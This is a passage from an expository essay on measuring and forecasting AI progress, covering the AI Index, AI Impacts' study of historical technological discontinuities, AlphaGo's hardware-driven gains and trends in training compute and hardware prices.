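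The 2018 edition added patents, more data by country, a summary of government plans for AI, and several experts' suggestions for filling the remaining gaps. The 2019 edition had three times as many datasets as the 2018 edition. More data did not always help. Brenden Lake, also of New York University, had devised the Omniglot Challenge to test whether a program can learn new concepts from very few examples, as people do. Programs had improved much more at one of its five tasks than at the other four. Lake told the committee that such progress could not be reduced to a single number or a single task.

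The 2019 chapter on performance ends with three questions: how to measure the efficiency of AI systems as well as their raw ability, how much each task should count in a benchmark made of many, and how to measure tasks on which there is no progress. Eckersley and Nasser had addressed the third question with their list of unmeasured problems. That question matters for early warning because a test on which every program scores zero looks useless until scores begin to rise.

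### The 2019 workshop

On 30 October 2019 the AI Index team brought more than 150 experts to Stanford to discuss such problems. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, summarise over 40 talks and group the difficulties under six headings:

| Problem | Why it is hard |
|---|---|
| Defining AI | Estimates of research, investment and jobs all depend on the definition |
| Measuring technical progress | Work on a single dataset can overstate progress, and researchers abandon easy datasets for harder ones |
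| Using data on publications | Analysts need to sort papers by field, and their authors by country and gender, without reliable methods |
| Measuring economic impact | Much of what goes into AI and comes out of it is intangible, and productivity gains take years |
| Measuring effects on society | Few organised records exist of who uses AI for social purposes, and where |
| Measuring risks and threats | It was unclear which metrics could track fake news, faked video, surveillance or autonomous weapons |

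The second problem, which had affected both the notebook and the Index, is that a program can overfit, learning the quirks of one test instead of the skill the test is supposed to measure. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave the example of language programs that scored highly at predicting the next words of a sentence. Such a program might well fail on "Father Chrostmas is also known as", while a person would ignore the misspelling and answer "Santa Claus". Potts recommended adversarial tests, which are easy for people and deliberately hard for current machines. These would have helped with Bowman's complaint, though a test built around the weaknesses of one generation of programs may be of little use for the next.

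The cost of research can also distort the record. Bernard Ghanem, who ran a yearly contest in recognising human activities in video, reported that scores were still improving but more slowly each year. Research on video needs a lot of data and computing power, so few groups can afford it. When scores level off, the problem may be hard, or it may only be that hardly anyone is working on it. Anyone using the scores as an early warning would have to find out which explanation was right.

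Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, opened the day with advice that applies directly to early warning. Researchers often care about outcomes too many years away to wait for, so they need short-term measures that predict those outcomes well. Testing whether a measure does this requires comparing its past values with what happened later. The Index, then two years old, had hardly any later outcomes to compare. Rachel Thomas, another speaker, added that people tend to measure what is easy to measure and cannot know in advance everything they will need.

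The workshop's discussion of risks produced mostly questions. Marta Kosmyna pointed out that governments keep much of their information on autonomous weapons secret, so outsiders can't count the weapons. Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US military, offered the most concrete idea. He suggested licensing military AI systems, much as states license people for certain jobs. A licence would act as a threshold, because a system without one would stay out of service. Lohn admitted that the necessary tests were not mature, and that nobody knew how much a system could learn before it needed a new licence.

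### The 2026 edition

The Index has grown much larger since then. The April 2026 edition has 423 pages, according to AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over welcome to the evaluation era* (2026). The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has sections on software, mathematics, finance, law, robotics, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for example by operating a web browser.

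Some of the notebook's empty entries now have numbers. For security bugs, the 2026 report has CyBench, a test of hacking skill. It also has three benchmarks for software. In the best known, SWE-bench, a program receives a description of a fault in real software and has to repair it.

According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, performance on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose problems human reviewers had checked, rose "from 60% to near 100% in a single year". A yearly report is badly suited to tracking such fast change. Readers see a benchmark with plenty of room left in one edition and a nearly saturated one in the next, but they can't tell whether scores climbed steadily or jumped in a single month.

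The Index copes with benchmarks that stop registering improvement mainly by tracking many benchmarks of different difficulty at once. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes some of the report's scores. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, the success rate rose from 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026. On τ-bench, where they chat with a customer while using a company's software, the top models scored between 62.9% and 70.2%. These tests could still register improvement when SWE-bench Verified no longer could. The drawback is that every new benchmark starts its own scale, so the Index has many short series, and none of them runs from 2017 to the present as the counts of papers do.

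The meaning of "near 100%" is also unclear. Stanford HAI's summary gives a plain percentage, but AI Accelerator Institute describes it as nearly 100% of the human baseline, which is a different claim if people do not solve every problem. There is good reason to doubt that it was a raw score. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A program that solved every problem correctly could therefore still score well below 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a very high raw score could partly reflect memorization.

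## AI Impacts and the search for sudden jumps

The EFF notebook and the AI Index record how well AI programs were doing at a given date. Katja Grace was more interested in whether progress over decades comes steadily or in leaps. The difference matters for early warning because anyone can extend a steady trend to estimate when it will reach a worrying level. A leap shortens the lead time by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the usual rate.

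### Progress in six areas of computing

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of how fast software had improved. Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped the records would help predict how fast a machine with human-level intelligence might keep improving. She called the report "a collection of first glances" and kept to areas where improvement is easy to measure.

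| Domain | What the programs do | Rate of improvement | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | Check whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once | 5–15% a year in recent contests | Not separated; contests ran on fixed hardware |
| Game playing | Play chess and Go | Chess: about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Go: about one stone a year for three | About half |
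| Factoring | Split a very large number into its prime factors | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Model fusion plasmas, for example | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Find the best plan or timetable | Some programs doubled in speed every year | None; tests used the same modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | Recognise speech, text and pictures | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, faster in some vision tasks | Not estimated |

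Elo points measure players' strength based on their results against each other. A player 100 points ahead of an opponent should score about 64% of the available points in their games. A stone is a unit of handicap in Go, based on the number of extra stones the weaker player has on the board at the start.

Grace's main finding was that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of total progress. She usually estimated this by subtracting the expected contribution of hardware from overall progress. In chess, a rule of thumb from online forums was that doubling the processor's speed adds 60 Elo points. If speeds double every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points that chess programs gained each year, and software for the other 20.

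The result of this subtraction depends heavily on how many points each doubling of speed is assumed to add, though. An older estimate was that a program needs six times the speed to search one move deeper, and gains about 200 points by doing so. That comes to 77 points per doubling, which leaves only about 11 points a year for software. Two computer-chess writers, David Levy and Monty Newborn, had matched ratings to search depth in a way that left no gain for software between 1978 and 1989. Grace found this implausible, and she had better evidence from a comparison on equal hardware, in which the leading chess program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of itself.

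Grace concluded that improvement is mostly incremental and looks fairly smooth on a scale of years, though progress on a single problem could be very different. In 1994, 1996 and 1998, the best SAT programs ran for 3,000 seconds on one test problem without solving it. In 2001 a program solved it in 2.9 seconds. Anyone who recorded only whether programs could solve the problem would have had no warning. João Marques-Silva, who compiled these times, had chosen his examples to show fast progress, so they are not typical. Grace therefore put more trust in contests, whose organisers choose the problems before they know the results.

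Machine learning turned out to be the domain that mattered most, and the 2013 report's evidence on it was mixed. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences were 90% accurate in 1992 and 93.2% accurate in 2008, on tests that are not strictly comparable. That is a small gain in accuracy, but it cut the error rate by about a third. Grace pointed out that progress that slows down on one scale always speeds up on some other scale, so whether returns are diminishing depends partly on the units.

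She also quoted two experts with very different impressions. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thought that language and vision programs usually reached a plateau well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly, though he allowed for startling exceptions. The machine-vision researcher Yann LeCun called AlexNet's 2012 victory in the ImageNet contest the field's "recent defining moment", with an error rate of 15% when everyone else got 25%. The long-run data fit Davis's view better, but LeCun was right about what came next, and by 2017 AI Impacts had added a note to its summary of the report warning that machine learning had sped up since 2013.

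### How to measure a jump in years

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts then turned from computing to technology in general. They wanted a base rate for how often technologies leap ahead of their trends, as a starting point for thinking about AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, explains that the likelihood of a leap affects what researchers should work on. If AI is likely to leap, they should spend more time on preparing for a leap or getting warning of it, and less on when present trends will reach human level.

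AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure:

1. Choose a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and find its past values. There must be at least two values before the one under test.
2. Decide whether the past trend was a straight line or an exponential, and in which year it began. The old rate is the average progress per year from that first value to the latest one before the test.
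3. Divide the new gain by the old yearly rate, then subtract the years that really passed.
4. Call the result substantial if it is at least ten years, and large if it is at least a hundred.
5. Judge whether the past trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real surprise. If so, the discontinuity is robust.

Suppose a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Comparing the new value with the predicted one gives the same answer. The trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190, which is 95 years of progress at 2 a year.

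For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with logarithms or, more simply, doublings. The atomic bomb is the most extreme case. Its metric is relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Grace (2020) gives the range before 1945 as roughly 0.5 to 2. The top of that range is slightly high, since *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940.

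The relative effectiveness of explosives rose from 0.5 around the year 800, the date of the earliest gunpowder in the data, to just under 2 in 1942. That is a little less than two doublings in roughly 1,140 years, or about 600 years per doubling. "Fat Man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, which is just over 11 doublings from 2. At the old rate, 11 doublings would have taken about 6,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the discontinuity at around 7,000 years.

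The number of years of earlier progress that the gain represents depends enormously on the shape of the trend. Explosives had gained about 1.5 units in 1,140 years, so at a constant rate a gain of 4,500 units would have taken more than three million years. When AI Impacts left out the early gunpowder and fitted an exponential to the rest, the estimate was still over 3,000 years. The gain was a leap by either estimate.

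Progress in chess was much smoother. In the Swedish association's ratings, the best program gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable departure from the trend came in 2008, when the top program was about four years ahead. This was partly an artefact, because the association moved its tests to faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. According to Grace's 2013 report, the average program on the list gained 120 points from the change of computers. At 50 points a year, that is 2.4 years of progress.

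### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. (Grace's 2020 summary gives 37 at the beginning and 38 at the end.) One event can produce several discontinuities. For example, a giant ship may set records for both weight and cargo space. The totals depend on whether one counts discontinuities or events, and on whether one includes discontinuities that failed the robustness test.

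| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Events behind all discontinuities | 63 | 29 |
| Events behind robust discontinuities | 15 | 10 |

The robustness test removed more than three-quarters of the discontinuities. Most of the rejected ones came from trends so short, sparse or irregular that no careful person would have trusted a forecast from them. These are the ten events that survived with a jump of at least a hundred years:

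| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
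| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic, for passengers and for weapons | 351 (for weapons) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material conducts without resistance | 140 |

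The base rate of sudden jumps in AI depends heavily on whether the risk tracks the passing of time or the pace of research, and AI Impacts' data aren't enough to tell which. The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, so a person who watched one trend for a decade would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing one. But AI Impacts also calculated that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. AI researchers can set 50 records on a popular benchmark within a few years. If each record carried an independent 1.4% risk, the chance of at least one such jump would be about 50%.

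The number of discontinuities also varied with the kind of metric. AI Impacts classed 16 trends as "product features", such as the size of ships, which are desirable but are not the main purpose of the product. These had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, and they had only two discontinuities, neither large. A good AI benchmark should belong with the six, which is mildly reassuring. But six trends are very few, and many benchmarks measure something narrower than what people want from AI.

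### Jumps that another trend could have predicted

A jump in one metric doesn't always surprise someone tracking a different one. Grace's best examples are Atlantic crossings.

For decades, passenger ships held the transatlantic speed record and improved it slowly. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed for ocean liners in 1909, but it could not fly anything like the 1,600 miles across. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and by the time one had the range to cross in a single flight, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The transatlantic record therefore jumped suddenly, even though aviation had progressed steadily for sixteen years.

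The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches under power. By Grace's rough calculation, a missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest earlier aeroplane crossing that AI Impacts recorded was at 288 knots. Someone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the first missile to cross would break the speed record by a huge margin. But they would have needed to watch short-range rockets, which held no transatlantic record at the time.

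Nuclear weapons came with much less warning. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, most physicists thought them impossible until a few years before their use. Extending the curve for chemical explosives would not have helped, because the energy came from a different source, the forces inside the atomic nucleus. Only someone who followed nuclear physics could have estimated the size of the jump.

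A discontinuity that comes without warning may still be a useful signal of fast progress in the years after it. The 1987 jump in superconductor temperatures came with a lasting increase in the rate of progress, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace noticed that this was common and suggested that people who see a jump should expect further fast progress, though she had not checked the pattern thoroughly.

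### Objections to the method

AI Impacts searched specifically for sudden jumps. Grace and her colleagues collected about ninety suggestions from friends, from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, and from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. Discover reported that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. A sample collected this way will contain far more jumps than a random one.

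AI Impacts agreed, and called its results a loose upper bound on how often leaps occur in similar technologies. That is a fair reply to the objection that the numbers are too high, but two gaps in the research weaken it. The researchers followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed leaps at other times, and they left about fifty of the suggestions uninvestigated or unfinished. Suggestions of famous inventions were often wrong, though. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and the cotton gin's jump of 10 to 25 years was not robust.

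The choice of metric is a more serious problem, because with enough ingenuity anyone can find a metric that jumps. AI Impacts gave the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap shop. It excluded contrived metrics like this, metrics nobody cares about, and close copies of metrics already known to jump. But even among reasonable metrics, the result can depend on which one is chosen. The telegraph's jump of 2,085 years is for a message of 140 characters. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

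Nuclear weapons look far less abrupt when measured by cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimated that one more Fat Man bomb would have cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars. It was as powerful as about 20,000 tons of TNT, so the cost was about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, against roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. Dividing the whole cost of the wartime bomb project among the first nine bombs raises the figure to about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a leap in cost-effectiveness. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* makes a similar argument using the cost per death, and puts nuclear weapons an order of magnitude ahead of firebombing only by 1950.

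AI Impacts took this as a reason to look for measures that don't change abruptly, since those are easier to forecast. But a military planner in 1940 with a perfect forecast of cost per ton would not have known that a single aeroplane would soon be able to destroy a city, so in this case the smoother metric was less useful for a warning.

The researchers could also choose which curve to fit. For most trends they considered only straight lines and exponentials. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew faster than exponentially, roughly along a hyperbola, and produced 17 discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. If the researchers had expected a hyperbola, all 17 would have disappeared, and the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year discontinuity would have shrunk to 11 or 13 years. The choice of curve also mattered for land speed records, which rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled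 cars appeared and by 164 afterward. Measured against the average over the record's whole history, AI Impacts found no discontinuity as large as ten years. When it split the history into separate trends, it found four, of 12 to 25 years.

Finally, one researcher decided, by her own judgement, which discontinuities were robust. Grace admitted that the data contained errors, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the events on her list. That margin of error seems acceptable for the broad claim that large, clear leaps are uncommon but do happen.

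The ten-year threshold causes the most trouble when applied to AI. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which consisted of two years of contest results, yet by LeCun's account AlexNet's result stunned the whole field. His figures help explain the difference. If the rest of the field went from an error of 28.2% in 2010 to about 25% in 2012, it was gaining 1.6 points a year. A ten-year leap would then have required an error of about 9%, but progress sped up so much that the contest's winners passed that level just two years later. At that pace, a leap of three or four years, which would be minor in the history of bridges, could use up all the time that anyone had to prepare.

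### AlphaGo as a test

AI Impacts' list of research projects, as quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, describes recent Go programs as a "particularly important" case to check for sudden jumps, after adjusting for hardware. But Go is not among the 21 case studies that AI Impacts completed. AI Impacts did collect Go ratings for another project, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, which repeats a programmer's warning that the early ratings were poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

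The best analysis came from Miles Brundage, who was working on ways to model AI progress. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015, and the president of the British Go Association called this a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which appeared the day before the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, argued that much of the apparent jump came from hardware. He compared the processors behind the leading programs, both general-purpose ones (CPUs) and the graphics chips that run neural networks quickly (GPUs):

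| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program | Slightly fewer than 48 | 0 |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest hardware tested | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, single machine in DeepMind's main comparison | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and another leading program, Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. With more hardware, its Elo rating rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. In the Go programs that Grace examined in her 2013 report, each doubling of computing power added around 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. Going from 1 GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, which would add roughly 800 points. This estimate fits the actual gain partly by luck,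 because the number of CPUs rose much less than the number of GPUs, but the size of the gain should not have astonished anyone who had read her report.

Ratings of earlier programs had mixed very different computers in the same way. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records matches against people, including a 2014 event that used laptops with two processor cores and AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, which used 1,202 CPUs. Brundage added that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most Go programs came from one or two people or a university group. He also noted that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from an online Go server. He proposed tracking several states of the art for each task, such as one for small teams with modest computers and another for large teams with enormous ones.

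Brundage's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledged. He thought AlphaGo probably was better than earlier programs on equal hardware, though nobody had measured by how much. Earlier programs relied on tree search, which explores possible future moves, but AlphaGo's neural networks beat every existing program of this kind without it. Extra hardware also helps only if a program can use it. The experiments in Grace's report show that Pachi, an earlier Go program, gained less from extra computers when they did not share fast memory. If Crazy Stone could not have made good use of 280 GPUs, AlphaGo's ability to do so was an advance in software. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster, which would have helped answer the question.

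It is easier to judge whether the trend gave any warning, because people made forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the curve of Go ratings and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by one year. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Brundage extended DeepMind's hardware curve from 2 seconds per move to 5 minutes, which is 150 times as much computation, and got a rating close to Lee's. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of beating Lee, and it won the match.

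So the ratings did contain a usable signal, and simple extrapolation beat the leading programmer's intuition. But Brundage also noted that ratings had risen more slowly in the years after 2011. If Yamashita had repeated his calculation at the beginning of 2015, he would probably have predicted a later date, and the more recent data would have made his forecast worse. Then, in 2015, a rich company put a large team and a great deal of hardware into a problem that mostly hobbyists and academics had worked on until then, a decision nobody could have predicted from a chart of Go ratings.

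## Hardware prices and training compute as advance indicators

Inputs such as computers, money, data and researchers' time can rise before results such as scores and ratings do, because a laboratory needs computers before it can train a program. A record of DeepMind's spending on AlphaGo, for example, might have given some warning of the jump in Go ratings.

Forecasts of computation help with early warning only if computation has a stable relation to performance. If ten times as much computation always halved a program's error rate, anyone who could predict the amount of computation could also predict the error rate. If the relation varies between methods and tasks, a rise in computation is a sign that someone is building a large system, but it can't be used to predict what the system will be able to do.

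### The price of computing

People who tried to predict AI often relied on the falling price of hardware, for example to estimate when a machine as powerful as the brain would become affordable. The usual unit of computing power is FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer can do each second. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) compared four long-run studies. The computing power a dollar could buy had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, and every 7.7 years on average since the 1940s.

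Grace (2017) checked whether the four-year rate still held, because many forecasts assumed it. A thousandfold error in one data point would not obscure the trend over several decades, which spans many powers of ten, but it would hide a few years of progress. The best data, on graphics chips, suggested that a tenfold improvement now took 10 to 16 years. In *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts admitted that it had found its mistakes by investigating results it thought implausible, so any remaining mistakes probably favoured results it found plausible.

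The rate also depends on the kind of arithmetic. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers than many other programs, and chip makers began devoting more of each chip to low-precision operations. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates that prices fall tenfold in 17 years for standard precision, 10 years for half precision, and 5 years for a combined multiply-and-add operation important in deep learning. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021, gives a faster overall rate than earlier work, a tenfold fall in about eight years. Prices have fallen faster still since 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute with databases on AI models and chips, reports in *Trends in AI* that a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, or ten times as much in just under six years.

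No one would have foreseen the growth in training compute between 2012 and 2017 from any of these rates. The price series suggested a slowdown. At one tenfold improvement in 12 years, a fixed budget would have bought less than three times as much computing power after five years. Even at the old rate of tenfold every four years, it would have bought only about 18 times as much. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, faster than ever before, mainly because laboratories found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

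### How OpenAI counted the operations

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made this growth widely known. The post is about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. Its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and for which there was enough information to estimate the amount.

OpenAI made the estimates in two ways, and used both where it could. AlexNet shows how they work:

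- **Counting operations.** AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one picture. Each step counts as two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as simply processing the picture. There were 1.2 million pictures, and the program went through them 90 times. Multiplying all this together gives nearly half a quintillion operations.
- **Timing the chips.** AlexNet's makers used two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip could do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that it achieved a third of that.

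OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show a trend this steep. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned entirely from games against itself, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, roughly 320,000 times as much as AlexNet.

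According to OpenAI, training compute doubled every 3.4 months. That is a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, which OpenAI rounded to "a factor of 10 each year". A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which at this rate take just over five years, the time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Under Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years, the yearly factor is only about 1.4.

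OpenAI advised that as long as the trend continued, it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities", and called for work on safety and malicious use to start at once. It cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would continue. In a 2019 addendum, it extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

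### Two replies

AI Impacts published two guest posts about the chart. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford the trend. His answer combined OpenAI's data with AI Impacts' prices. The largest training runs were growing tenfold about every year, while computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million and worked out when the bill would exceed what various payers could manage:

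| Who pays | Most they could spend on one run | How long the trend could last from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion, about a year's research budget | 3.5–4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP | 5–6 years |
| The US government, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper than expected | $200 billion | Up to about 10 years |

Carey mistakenly used 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise, as the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting this makes the limits in the first two rows three to six months earlier, which does not change his conclusion. He stressed that the limits were upper bounds and that the trend might stop sooner. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five more years, which Carey called "a bold prediction".

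Carey then compared the trend with the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within three and a half years. But the estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, which was too wide for anyone to have used the comparison to set a threshold. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already passed the lowest estimate.

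Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that the chart could just as easily be a reason not to expect powerful AI soon. If AI's improvement between 2012 and 2017 took 18 doublings of computation instead of the two or three people had assumed, each doubling achieved much less than they thought. If the growth in computation was also unsustainable, progress should slow soon, with AI still at a disappointing level. Garfinkel considered this the natural reading, because in other fields, such as drug development, people usually worry when spending rises much faster than results.

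He allowed for exceptions. If a machine needs some minimum amount of computation to match the brain, faster growth would make that possible sooner. The chart also covered only the richest projects, so it would be of little use if progress depended on what a typical good researcher could afford.

### How the trend continued

Later work confirmed OpenAI's measurement but not its continuation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems, against 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. For roughly the same period they got almost the same doubling time, though with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Over longer periods growth was much slower:

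| Estimate | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest training runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems, 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Exceptionally large systems, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
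| Epoch AI | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Over three years, that rate multiplies compute by about 85, while OpenAI's rate multiplies it by about 1,500.

The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI published the chart. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) counted about ten doublings in the computation used for the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one in the following three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a run on the trend line in 2021 would need about 100 times as much as GPT-3. That estimate looks too low, since extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero gives several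 thousand times as much.

One explanation is that OpenAI's data ended with an outlier. Sevilla and colleagues think a separate group of very large systems, funded by big companies, appeared in late 2015. A single line drawn from ordinary systems to this group would be too steep. They aren't confident that this group is separate, and they warn that outliers can easily dominate trends in record-setting systems.

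Carey was therefore right that the trend could not last, and Brockman's forecast failed. But the trend stopped long before Carey's limits. GPT-3 probably cost between $5 million and $12 million to train, according to Lyzhov, about as much as AlphaGo Zero and less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a technology company could spend. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, converted to OpenAI's unit. That is just short of the median brain estimate, which Carey's projection would have passed around the beginning of 2022.

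Cost may still limit the growth of training compute. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and it estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. The leading laboratories have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it, which can't go on indefinitely.

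Garfinkel correctly predicted the growth in computation but not what followed. The largest training runs barely grew for three years, yet language models improved enormously in that time. His forecast assumed that computation was one of the main drivers of progress, as OpenAI had claimed, but the total computation in the largest runs predicted progress poorly over the next few years.

### What a reader could have inferred about 2020

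Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero to May 2020 would have predicted a training run about 550 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's. That forecast of computation was a false alarm. OpenAI's advice to prepare for much more capable systems holds up better, but OpenAI did not say which abilities to expect or when, so nobody could have checked the advice as a forecast.

Because it combined different fields, the chart also hid the important growth in language models. In OpenAI's worked examples, the largest language system is Google's translation program of 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 35 times as much compute. The real increase may be larger, because OpenAI had raised its estimate for the translation program about 32-fold to allow for the extra data in the commercial version. A chart of language models alone would have kept rising while the overall record for training compute hardly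 moved. Sevilla and colleagues report that the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) in language models began to double every four to eight months sometime between 2016 and 2018.

Even someone who forecast training compute perfectly could not have predicted from it how well programs would perform. By OpenAI's estimates, VGG and ResNet, two of the ImageNet programs, took almost the same amount of compute to train, about 0.1 petaflop/s-days each. Yet VGG's error was 7.3% in 2014 and ResNet's was 3.57% in 2015. The comparison is rough because contest entries often combined several networks, but a better design clearly accounted for much of the improvement.

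Anyone who looked only at the largest training runs would have missed the most important design for language models. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, appears in OpenAI's appendix of notable results that needed little computation. Training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of the total for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of OpenAI's chart.

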